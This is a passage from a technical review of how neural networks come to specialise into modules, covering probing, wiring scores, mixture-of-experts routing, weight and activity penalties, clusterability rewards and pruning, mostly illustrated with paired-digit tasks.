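A probe can identify the digit from a module's neurons even if the module has never been trained. Each neuron computes a random mixture of the pixels, and different digits tend to produce different mixtures. Given 100 of these mixtures, a probe can learn which combination of them indicates a 3. Its success shows only that the image reached the module, not that the module learned to recognise digits. A probe can likewise identify the other module's digit without the module having learned to recognise it, if enough information about that digit leaks across the connections.

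The earlier version of the study addressed this by adding a bottleneck of five neurons between a module and its output. The network learns the main task with the bottleneck in place, and the probe then receives only those five neurons' activities. Five random mixtures distinguish ten handwritten digits much less well than 100 do, so a probe is unlikely to succeed unless training has made the module pass on the digit's identity.

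The bottleneck is a practical safeguard, but a network could still get around it. Even two numbers are enough to identify ten digits, for example by placing them at ten points around a circle. The bottleneck also affects the specialisation it is supposed to help measure. Béna and Goodman found more specialisation in networks with a bottleneck, perhaps because it leaves less of the computation to the output layer and more to the modules. Scores from networks with and without a bottleneck are therefore not directly comparable.

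### How much wiring a high score allows

The structural score, Q, is the share of connections that lie inside the modules, minus the share to expect if the same connections were placed at random. There are 2*n*² connections inside the two modules and 2*pn*² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). With two equal modules, random placement would put half of them inside. This gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

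The maximum is 0.5, when no connections cross. For modules of 25 neurons, which have 625 possible connections in each direction, the formula gives these values.

| p | Connections each way | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

The networks' weak specialisation at Q scores above 0.4 is less puzzling given that about 62 connections still run each way between the modules at p = 0.1, although passing one bit would be enough. All three measures of specialisation rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. In the earlier version, which used modules of 100 neurons, two of the measures rose only when Q passed 0.49, which corresponds to about 100 connections each way.

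Part of this sharpness comes from the scale of Q. Its last 0.09 covers the range from 62 connections down to one, so any change over that range looks sudden. Béna and Goodman also plotted specialisation against *p* on a logarithmic scale, which spreads the range out and shows the relationship more clearly. Anyone who uses Q to predict what modules do should probably report the number of connections as well.

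A more serious problem is that networks with modules of 25 neurons and very few connections between them were right only about 60% of the time. A network can reach that figure by always returning the second digit, without comparing parities. So the networks that specialised most clearly may have been reading two digits and barely combining them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks with 100-neuron modules also specialised late, and the researchers made sure that those performed well.

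Béna and Goodman suggest that the task may be partly responsible. The modules need to exchange so little that even a few connections are more than enough, so specialisation might appear at lower values of Q in a task that required more communication. They propose a task in which the experimenter can vary how much communication is required. The sum modulo 10, which needs about 3.3 bits, would be an easy first step.

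### What made the modules specialise

When each module saw only one digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules, which makes sense because a module can learn about the other digit only through those connections. Separate inputs also make the modules much more specialised before training starts, so a high score in these networks shows only that training preserved the separation, not that it created it.

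Giving both modules the same inputs is the better test, because either module could then do the whole task. Specialisation was much lower in this case, but it didn't vanish. It depended on module size, and appeared when the modules became too small for either one to identify both digits. When a module has plenty of neurons, the task doesn't reward it for ignoring one of the digits it receives. Similarly, in Bullinaria's what-and-where networks, splitting became useful again once connections were scarce.

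Modules also specialised more when they fed a shared readout than when they competed to determine the output, probably because competition tends to leave one module making the decision, as described above.

Strongly correlated digits prevented specialisation, but part of this effect may come from how the score is calculated. If half of the right digits are copies of the left one and the rest are random, the right digit can be predicted with 55% accuracy from a module that encodes only the left one, which rescales to 0.5. If the probe uses pairs with the same correlation, even two perfectly specialised modules score only 0.5, and if the digits always match, they score 0. Probing with independent digits would be fairer, even when the network was trained on correlated ones.

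Capacity may also help explain why modules specialised more when each had its own set of letters. Béna and Goodman point out that recognising two different sets takes more capacity than recognising one set twice, though the difference would matter little in a large network.

### Specialisation over time

In a recurrent network, specialisation can also be measured at each time step. Béna and Goodman did this in the fused layout while controlling when the modules could communicate. With many connections between the modules, specialisation fell as soon as communication began, then stayed level. The images didn't change, so the modules had little new information to exchange after the first exchange.

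When the researchers added fresh noise to the images at every step, specialisation in densely connected networks kept falling, especially when the noise was strong. Each step now brought new information about both digits, so continued communication was more useful.

In a third experiment, each digit emerged from noise at a random time. When only the left digit had appeared, both modules specialised in it, because the right module had no other digit to process. Once the right digit appeared, the right module switched to it. Both modules then gradually became less specialised. All these changes happened faster in networks with more connections.

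An experimenter who measures only the last step could therefore miss a clear division that existed two steps earlier. Any recurrent network that first reads its inputs and then combines them is likely to look less specialised at the end.

### When the modules have to match the data

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, worked out mathematically when a split network learns the structure its designer intended. Their datasets have some features that recur across examples, such as size, shape and colour, and others that identify a single example, like a serial number.

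Three yes-or-no features give eight possible objects. A linear network that uses only the three recurring features can learn the mapping for all eight from any three objects whose features are linearly independent. Three objects picked at random meet this condition 57% of the time, and four picked at random include three that meet it 91% of the time. A network that relies on the serial numbers has to be trained on all eight.

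In Jarvis and colleagues' linear model, an undivided network always mixes the two kinds of feature because they occur together in the training data. Splitting the network by output only partly helps, because the module for recurring features still receives the serial numbers as input. The module learns the reusable mapping only if the designer separates both the inputs and the outputs perfectly. They illustrate how demanding this is with a module that should learn to detect red. If many of the red images also contain a Ferrari logo, the module may learn the logo as well.

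The next experiment used a convolutional network on images of three MNIST digits in a row, forming a number from 0 to 999. The network used 30 outputs to name the individual digits and 1,000 outputs to identify the whole number. In the undivided network, the error on individual digits couldn't fall far until the error on the whole number had fallen too. The split network had a separate set of filters for each kind of output, each half the size of the undivided network's set. The half that named digits reached almost no error on new images. It generalised better than the half that identified whole numbers, and better than the undivided network did on either task.

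This is good evidence that a correct split helps. It is weaker evidence on whether the split would emerge from training alone, because the designer decided which outputs each half would serve. One half also identifies all three digits, so the experiment doesn't test for a separate module per digit.

Earlier modular systems had trouble getting each module to take one subtask. Jarvis and colleagues describe modules that became coupled during training, so that they worked well only alongside the partners they had trained with. Preventing this required strong task-specific penalties. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* reports a milder problem on its sine-wave task, where ordinary training brought the modules closer to the target modules, but a special choice of starting weights brought them closer still.

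A closer match doesn't always improve the result, though. In that paper's test with heavy noise added to training images made of several photographs, the undivided network scored 21.8%, the modular network with ordinary training 24.3%, and the modular network with special starting weights 24.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from having modules.

### Routing each example to a module

In a routed network, a router decides how much each module contributes to the answer for a given example. Engineers usually call such a system a mixture of experts. If ŷₘ is the answer of module *m* and pₘ is its share, the network's answer is

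ŷ = Σ pₘ ŷₘ

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether routers learn to give each module one job. Their tasks are synthetic and involve no images. In the simplest, the network receives two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label *c* that says which rule applies. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

so each rule is a different weighted sum. Other versions use sequences, with rules suited to recurrent networks or to attention, the mechanism in transformers that combines information from different positions. There are always as many modules as rules, from 2 to 32, so a perfect one-to-one division is possible.

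They compared four kinds of model, all of which receive the rule label. The last column shows how often each kind performed best.

| Model | What determines the routing | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | There are no modules | 10.8% of experiments |
| Learned routing | Training, using the numbers and the label | 7.3% |
| Learned routing from the label only | Training, but the numbers can't influence it | 20.5% |
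| Routing by the true rule | The designer | 61.4% |

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Collapse means that the network underuses some of its modules. Let p(m) be the average share of module *m* and R the number of rules, all equally common. Mittal and colleagues use two measures:

Average collapse = R/(R − 1) × Σ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

Worst collapse = 1 − R × min p(m)

Suppose there are four rules. Modules 1 and 2 each handle one rule, module 3 is never active, and module 4 handles the other two. The shares are 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. Only module 3 falls below a quarter, so average collapse is 4/3 × 0.25, or 0.33. Worst collapse is 1, the maximum.

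A router that picks modules at random uses them all equally, so it has no collapse, but it has no specialisation either. Specialisation therefore needs separate measures. The first, alignment, is the distance between the table of how often each module is active for each rule and the nearest perfect one-to-one assignment. The second is based on mutual information, which is how much knowing the module reveals about the rule. In the example this is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so the score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, where 0 is perfect. The third, adaptation, checks whether module use changes in step with how common the rules are.

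Across about 20,000 trained models, modules specialised more with learned routing than with random routing, but far less than with the true assignment. Both collapse and poor specialisation worsened as the number of rules increased. Hiding the numbers from the router helped only a little, even though the router then saw only the label.

The networks with learned routing could have represented the perfect division, but training failed to find it. They also gained little from their modules, beating the single network in 59.6% of experiments in a direct comparison. Single networks often did as well or better when there were few rules, but routing by the true rule brought large gains when there were many.

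Applying these results to paired digits requires some care. In these experiments, each example or sequence step follows one rule, so a perfect router can leave all the other modules idle. Two digits side by side always require both subtasks. Among image tasks, Filan and colleagues' mixture is closer to these experiments, because each picture shows either a digit or lines.

### Collapse in routed image networks

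Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, explain how collapse reinforces itself. A module that happens to respond slightly more strongly receives more images, so it learns more, becomes more useful and receives even more images. If all the images end up going to the same module out of four equal ones, three quarters of the layer's neurons go unused.

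They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules and let only the most active one respond to each image. To prevent collapse, they added two terms to the training error, neither of which uses the class labels. One rewards a clear choice of module for each image, and the other equal use of the modules over a batch of images. Both are needed because sending every image to one module would satisfy the first, and spreading each image evenly over all four would satisfy the second.

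On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the choice of module then carried 0.649 nats of information about the class, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules. In an ordinary network divided into four blocks, the most active block carried 0.036 nats. Accuracy was almost the same, at 57.8% for the modular network and 58.8% for the ordinary one. Similar classes, such as different kinds of dog, tended to go to the same module.

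Removing the modules gives less support for the idea that each one takes a single subtask. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that most often responded to it, then removed each module and compared the damage to its assigned classes with the damage to the others.

| Network and layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed, second hidden layer | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 |
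| Ordinary, second hidden layer | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 |
| Routed, third hidden layer | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.1 |
| Ordinary, third hidden layer | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the routed network's information score was about 18 times higher than the ordinary network's, but its gap in the removal test was hardly any larger. The routed network had a clearly larger gap only in the third layer. A module's response to a class is evidently a poor guide to how much the class depends on that module. Arbitrary blocks of neurons in the ordinary network can also produce a sizeable gap, so a removal test on built-in modules needs such blocks as a control.

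With four modules, a router with its own trained weights did about as well as the version that chose the most active module. With 16, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for the other version. It used its modules fairly evenly in both cases, so collapse onto a few modules doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

A network can use its experts evenly without any of them specialising, as random routing already showed, and a recent language experiment found the same with known tasks. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, trained small transformers on sentences stating facts, treating each kind of fact as a task. With 20 tasks and seven experts, ordinary training spread the tasks over the experts without a clear pattern, and so did training with a penalty on uneven use. Tasks and experts matched clearly only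 when the researchers gave the router an assigned expert for each task. Accuracy was similar in all three cases, so finding the match without this help would have gained the network little.

Routers can find a known division when it is obvious enough in the data. Nandakumar and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a router learns the clusters that its inputs come from. *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) gave two experts points from 20 clusters, seven forming a ring and 13 forming a straight band. One expert took all the ring clusters and the other took all the band clusters. The same paper proposes an image test that mixes CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, with SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The correct routing is known there too, although telling a house number from an animal is much easier than telling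 "inside" from "touching".

The designer's division may also not be the best one. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts performed better when their router had no labels than when they received images according to class labels. The unlabeled router's assignments were related to the classes but followed the natural groupings in the network's activity more closely. A measure such as alignment would have given this network a lower score, because it counts any departure from the designer's list as an error.

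## Changing the training so that subtasks separate

If ordinary training produces a network without modules, either the task doesn't divide well or nothing in the training pushed the network to divide it. An experimenter can often tell which by changing the training slightly and looking for modules again. If modules appear and accuracy barely drops, the task can be divided but ordinary training did not favour it. If modules appear but accuracy drops a lot, the parts shared between subtasks were probably useful. If no modules appear, the change may have been too weak.

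Modules reveal more about the task when they form under a change that contains less information about the subtasks. A penalty on all weights contains none, while an architecture with one part per digit contains nearly all of it.

### A price on every weight

Shi and colleagues made a change of the first kind. They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. In most of their experiments, the input was two whole numbers rather than a pair of images. The numbers, *a* and *b*, ranged from 0 to 127, and each was written as seven binary digits. The network had to compute five rules at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Each rule had its own seven outputs.

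Training minimised

average error on the five rules + *c* × (sum, over the weight matrices, of the average |*w*|)

where a weight matrix holds all the weights between one layer and the next, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments that compare strengths, the paper's scale is five times *c*, so "strength 5" means *c* = 1.

This penalty can favour separation where ordinary weight decay does not. The table compares two pairs of neurons. In the first pair, one neuron carries *a* and the other carries *b*, each through a single weight of 1. In the second pair, the neurons carry the mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2 through four weights in total, each about 0.71 in size.

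| Penalty on each weight | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Square of its size (weight decay) | 2 | 2 |
| Its size | 2 | 2.83 |
| Square root of its size | 2 | 3.36 |

Shi and colleagues tried all three at strength 5. The second and third produced compact subnetworks that preserved their own rules, and weights in the deeper layers became more specialised. Squared weights gave larger subnetworks, worse performance on each rule and less specialisation.

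### Scoring the weights

To score a weight for a rule, the researchers switch the weight off, sum the squared changes in the rule's seven outputs, and average that sum over the examples. If switching off a weight shifts one output by 0.2 on every example and leaves the other six unchanged, its score for that rule is 0.04. They score each of the 194,700 weights for all five rules.

A weight belongs to a rule's subnetwork if its score is in the top quarter for its matrix and also above a tiny minimum. In a network trained without the penalty, nearly every weight has some effect, so the top-quarter cutoff sets the size of each subnetwork at about a quarter of the weights, whatever the network has learned. With a strong penalty, most weights fall below the minimum and the subnetworks shrink. In the most extreme case, the subnetwork for *a*(*a* + *b*) contained about 1% of the network's weights.

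Keeping a fixed quarter of the weights also makes the comparison between networks uneven, because it removes many useful weights from a dense network but few from a sparse one. We would therefore expect some of the improvement in the subnetworks' performance from any method that concentrates a network's computation in fewer weights, even one that doesn't separate the rules.

A separate measure, the concentration score, addresses this more directly. For each weight, the researchers calculate what share of its importance belongs to each rule, square the five shares and add them up. They rescale the sum so that a weight scores 1 if it serves only one rule and 0 if it serves all five equally. A weight that serves two rules equally scores 0.375. A layer's score is the average over its selected weights, with more important weights counting for more.

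Without the penalty, the median scores after 5,000 passes through the training data were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. At a penalty strength of 5, the third layer's score rose to 0.883. Its median had been roughly that of a weight serving two or three rules, and was now nearly that of a weight serving one. Doubling the strength to 10 gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. The second layer reached intermediate scores, and the first stayed comparatively unspecialised at every strength.

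If each rule's quarter of the weights were chosen at random, and all the chosen weights were equally important, the score would be about 0.51. The unpenalised network scores 0.277, so it reuses weights across rules more than this simple version of chance predicts. But the chance value rises when a few weights are much more important than the rest, which is likely in a sparse network. An easy control would be to shuffle each rule's scores among the weights, which would show how much of the 0.883 comes from this unevenness.

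### Why the deepest layer separates most

Shi and colleagues suggest that the early layers work on inputs that every rule needs, while later layers transform those inputs into quantities that are easier to assign to one rule. They support this with a proof for a linear approximation of the network, where the penalty can separate out each rule's weights if the features are distinct enough, though this is harder when the features are strongly correlated.

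The output layout could explain the specialisation more simply. Each rule has its own outputs, so if the penalty leaves a neuron with outgoing connections only to the addition outputs, the weights leading into it can affect only addition. Specialisation can therefore spread backwards from the outputs without the network dividing the computation in any deeper sense. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that the layout of inputs and outputs matters more than the functions. A version in which all five rules shared one set of outputs, with an extra input to indicate the rule, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

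The penalty may encourage sharing in the first layer. It averages over each matrix, and the first matrix has only 4,200 weights, compared with 90,000 in each of the next two. A weight of a given size therefore adds about 21 times as much to the penalty in the first matrix, so having several rules use the same weight reduces the penalty more there. With pairs of digit images, the first matrix has 470,400 weights, and each adds only about a fifth as much as a weight of the same size in the next matrix. The same depth pattern might not appear with the images, and the published depth scores cover only the binary numbers.

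### The digit pairs

Each rule's weights also preserved that rule better than the others in the 30 networks trained on digit pairs, where the network must recognise the digits before calculating with them.

All 30 networks had the penalty, with *c* = 5, five times the value that produced the score of 0.883. There were no networks trained on the same images without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty caused the separation. The comparison of penalty strengths that supports a causal claim used binary numbers.

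The measure of success, relative accuracy, is also lenient. It divides a subnetwork's accuracy by the full network's and counts each binary digit separately, so on *d*₁² a subnetwork that ignored both images could score at least 0.76 by always giving the more common value in each position. The study also tests only what the kept weights can do, and not whether the network can still compute the other four rules after one rule's subnetwork is removed, so it provides no double dissociation.

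The results for the diagnostic don't show how much the penalty reduces the full network's accuracy. A penalty could make the full network much worse and still produce excellent relative accuracies. An experiment on binary numbers gives some reason for concern. The researchers made errors on one rule count five times as much (*c* = 5), which also weakened the penalty relative to that rule. Across 150 comparisons, rules that gained accuracy tended to gain weights too, with a correlation of 0.78. This suggests that the penalty had been removing weights the network could have used, although the correlation can't prove it.

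The rules remained entangled in the same experiment. Emphasising multiplication or *a*(*a* + *b*) improved performance on all five rules on average, whereas emphasising either square improved performance on that square and worsened it on the others. Emphasising addition worsened performance on every group compared, including addition itself.

### Reusing the pieces

A module should be useful outside the network where it formed. Shi and colleagues tested this by building *a*(*a* + *b*) from subnetworks for simpler rules, without further training. In one version, the addition subnetwork computes *a* + *b*, and the researchers round its outputs to binary digits and pass them and *a* to the multiplication subnetwork. In the other, separate subnetworks compute *a*² and *ab*, and the addition subnetwork adds the results.

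At strengths 5 and 10, both versions matched or beat the full network on *a*(*a* + *b*). This is better evidence of a usable addition routine than a high concentration score is, because the multiplication subnetwork takes the addition subnetwork's sums as input.

However, the researchers connected the subnetworks by hand, which they could do because every rule uses the same binary code for its inputs and outputs. An ordinary network would have to learn this routing, which Csordás and colleagues think is hard. Recombination also worked without the penalty, though with much larger subnetworks, so it doesn't require clean separation. The method would need to change for digit pairs, where the inputs are images but the outputs are binary numbers.

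### Goals that change but keep their subtasks

Another approach is to keep changing what the network must do with its subtasks. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) used simulated evolution instead of ordinary training. In one task, a small network had to detect patterns on the left and right sides of a pixel grid. The goal alternated between detecting whether both sides had a pattern and detecting whether either side did. The two detectors were useful for both goals, and only the final step had to change. Networks evolved under alternating goals became modular, while those with a fixed goal generally did not.

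The reason is that a modular network can adapt by changing a few connections, whereas a non-modular one may have to change many. But this result may be fragile. A group of researchers who tried to repeat the pixel experiment reported on an online forum that it did not replicate as the paper describes.

They also worried that a network switching between two goals might become good at that particular switch without forming general modules. They proposed drawing the goals from a large set, so that the network would never train on the same one twice. For two MNIST digits, *x* and *y*, the goal would be *ax* + *by*, with new values of *a* and *b* every so often. The network would not receive *a* and *b* as inputs and could learn about them only through its errors.

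A forum reader tried this on a small scale. The network saw two digits side by side and had only two neurons in its second-to-last layer. One version always learned *x* + *y*. In the other, *a* and *b* were random nonzero whole numbers from −8 to 8 that changed every ten passes through the data. Both versions trained for 100 passes, and the second ended with ten passes on *x* + *y*.

To measure modularity, the experimenter kept one digit image fixed, replaced the other and compared the network's activity before and after. If *v* and *w* are the two lists of activities, the measure is

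|*v* − *w*| / √(|*v*| |*w*|)

The experimenter expected a lower value in a network with a separate part for each digit, because many of its neurons should stay the same. The value averaged about 0.68 with the fixed sum and 0.55 with varying coefficients, over roughly four random starts each. Once or twice, the network with varying coefficients failed to learn anything. The experimenter thought the difference was real but was dissatisfied with the measure.

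That dissatisfaction seems justified. Rotating the axes of the activity doesn't change the lengths of *v* and *w* or the distance between them. A network with a separate set of neurons for each digit therefore gets the same value as one that mixes the digits in every neuron but keeps them in separate directions. The lower value shows that replacing a digit moved the activity less relative to the activity's size, not that fewer neurons responded.

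The goals have a similar blind spot. With a fixed sum, one of the two neurons before the output could carry *x* + *y* and the other could do nothing. With varying coefficients, the network benefits from keeping both digits available, but it can do so by carrying *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, because

*ax* + *by* = ½(*a* + *b*)(*x* + *y*) + ½(*a* − *b*)(*x* − *y*)

The last layer can therefore adapt to every new goal even when both neurons depend on both digits. Varying the coefficients rewards a network for keeping information about each digit, but doesn't specifically reward putting each digit in its own neuron. A follow-up should measure how much each neuron changes when the left digit changes and when the right one does. It should also combine the varying goals with a training pressure that treats individual neurons differently from other directions in activation space.

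### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues got subtasks to separate by adding noise during training that depended on each neuron's activity. Their task was to compute four functions of four separate numbers, and it involved no images. The noise had a variance proportional to |*h*|^α, where *h* is the neuron's activity. The connections divided into four groups with α = 1 or 2, but stayed mixed with α = 0, which makes the noise equally strong for every neuron.

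When a neuron sends its activity *h* through a weight *W*, the noise adds an error with variance proportional to *W*²|*h*|^α. If α is 0, the variance is proportional to *W*², the ordinary weight decay penalty, which doesn't distinguish separate neurons from mixed ones. If α is 2, the network can reduce the error by keeping *W*²*h*² low, which depends on each neuron's activity as well as its weights. Adding *W*²*h*² directly to the training error gives the penalty that separated the functions without any noise.

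The result fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues. In the earlier example with two sources, each neuron's squared outgoing weights sum to 1, so the new penalty equals the energy of the activity and favours separate neurons in the same cases. Experimenters who use this penalty on digit pairs should therefore still include every pair.

A plain penalty on activity also separated the functions, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. Multiplying the activity by the outgoing weights avoids this, because a neuron with weak outgoing connections is barely penalized and can become active again later. A penalty on the sizes of the weights alone, like the one Shi and colleagues used, gave sparse connections that Qian and colleagues did not count as modular. The disagreement may come partly from how modularity was measured, since Qian and colleagues used a measure that groups neurons with similar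 inputs and becomes unstable when many connections disappear.

Dropout had the same effect as the noise. Switching off a neuron at random causes an error equal to its activity, so the variance grows with *h*². This may help explain why dropout raised modularity more than weight penalties did in Lange and colleagues' networks, although near-copies of neurons could still account for much of that result.

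Two other tasks are more relevant to adding digits because they required the network to combine its inputs. In the first, the network had to mix two of the four numbers before applying the functions. In the second, it had to mix two of the results afterwards. With the new penalty, the network did the mixing in the first layer for the first task and in the last layer for the second, and kept four separate groups everywhere else. This suggests that a network trained this way to add two digits would keep the parts that read each digit separate until the addition.

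Stronger noise produced cleaner groups but a higher error on new examples, and the researchers chose a level that roughly balanced the two. The direct penalty avoids the disruption caused by noisy training but still needs a lot of data, because the network must discover which inputs each output can ignore. If the data needed really grew exponentially with the number of inputs, the method would be impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so only an experiment can show how much data the method would need.

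### Penalising connections between chosen groups

An experimenter can also choose the groups beforehand and penalise the connections between them. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with a penalty on poor clusterability, and also tried clustered starting weights. Both methods made the trained networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked whether such groups also do different jobs. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four equal groups, usually just by their order in the layer. Their measure of clusterability is

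*C* = (sum of *w*² inside the groups) / (sum of all *w*²)

and training rewards the network for a high *C* as well as for correct answers. With four groups, random weights give about 0.25. An ordinary network for CIFAR-10 photographs was close to chance even after a search for the best groups, at 0.6 for two groups, where chance is 0.5.

The method separates the weights into groups well. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition completely while every part of it became fully clusterable. In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the set of weights needed for each class was 61% larger on average without the clusterability reward than with it. The researchers argue that the connections between groups were too few to account for this difference. Results on MNIST were similar.

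The groups were no more specialised than groups in ordinary networks. One group in the clustered CIFAR-10 network was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary groups in a network trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes. Language models showed little specialisation of either kind, and a version of Gemma trained on chemistry questions performed worse with the reward than without it.

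So the wiring can easily become modular without changing how the network divides the work. This may be partly because the reward applies to each weight matrix separately. Unless the groups match from one matrix to the next, the following layer can mix everything again, and nothing forces the network to keep a whole computation inside one group. Golechha and colleagues point out that deeper modules would require matching groups. They also suspect that their modules were the wrong size for the tasks they tested. CIFAR-10 can't settle this because it has no list of subtasks. A task that involves naming two digits would give each of two groups an obvious job, which is to name one of the digits.

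### Depth and the choice of connections

The number of layers in a network and the connections that survive pruning may also affect whether reusable parts form. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied networks that draw pictures instead of recognising them. Each network learns a single picture, such as a skull, a butterfly or an apple. It receives a pixel's coordinates and returns the pixel's colour.

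They pruned these networks by removing one of each pair of neurons in the same layer that responded almost identically, then training again. In one case, this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. The remaining neurons responded to clearer shapes, often with the left-right symmetry of the picture. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect, so which weights remained mattered more than how many.

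To score a network, the researchers changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether the result still showed the same object. The score is the proportion of weights for which it answered yes. Networks pruned by the standard methods scored 0. Those pruned by similarity scored at least 0.05, and better optimisers raised the score. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers.

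This is only indirect evidence about subtasks. The pictures don't come with a list of parts, and a weight passes if changing it leaves a skull still looking like a skull, regardless of what else the weight does. The result closest to a multitask test is discouraging, because the same pruning method no longer produced clear, reusable features when one network had to learn three pictures.

Do and colleagues also give a theory of why the right depth and width matter. A task that combines *P* basic operations in a balanced tree needs at least log₂(*P* + 1) layers, rounded up. They derive an upper limit on the share of good solutions that are compositional, which shrinks as the network gets wider or deeper. They then argue that at the smallest suitable size nearly all solutions must be compositional, so training has to find one, but this doesn't follow because the actual share could be far below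 the upper limit. For three operations with two inputs each, the smallest network in their theory has a width of six and two layers, and their formula puts the limit at 56%.

It is still reasonable for a tester who finds no modules to try several network depths before attributing the result to the task, especially since the pruning method in Neural Sculpting found the two digit-reading modules only in deeper networks.

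### Giving the network the structure of the task

When penalties fail, the designer can build the known division into the network and see whether it helps. Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, used tasks with a simple known structure to compare networks given different amounts of this information, from an ordinary dense network to one with a hierarchy of modules that could each be used more than once. Reusing modules made learning more efficient, improved generalisation, and helped when there was little training data.

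For two digits, the equivalent would be a single digit reader applied to each image, followed by an adder. If this network learned the sum from far fewer examples than an undivided one, the designer's division would describe the task well, but that would not show that an undivided network had been close to finding it. This approach also requires the designer to know the structure beforehand, and a wrong division could prevent the network from learning a better one.

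Qian and colleagues tested a similar kind of network on functions of two numbers, of the form

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = χ[ψ₁(*x*₁) + ψ₂(*x*₂)]

A digit sum has the same form if ψ₁ and ψ₂ read the digits and χ turns their total into the required answer. The modular network processed each input separately before combining the results. In the first test, the researchers trained it only on examples in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ had the same sign and tested it on examples with opposite signs. Its error was almost the same on both sets, while a fully connected network did much worse on the examples with opposite signs.

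The correct structure did not guarantee success. In about two or three runs out of 20, the modular network learned a different pair of component functions that fitted the training data equally well but gave wrong answers on the new combinations. Training on more kinds of combination should make this less likely, because fewer alternative pairs would fit the data.

The built-in modules also need enough layers to compute their functions. In the task with four separate functions, Qian and colleagues put three fully connected layers after the modules. When each module had only one layer, the later layers did part of the computation. With two or more layers per module, the modules computed the functions themselves, even though the later layers could have done so. A built-in digit reader that doesn't fully identify its digit may therefore need more layers, which is worth testing before concluding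 that the network tends to share the work across its parts.
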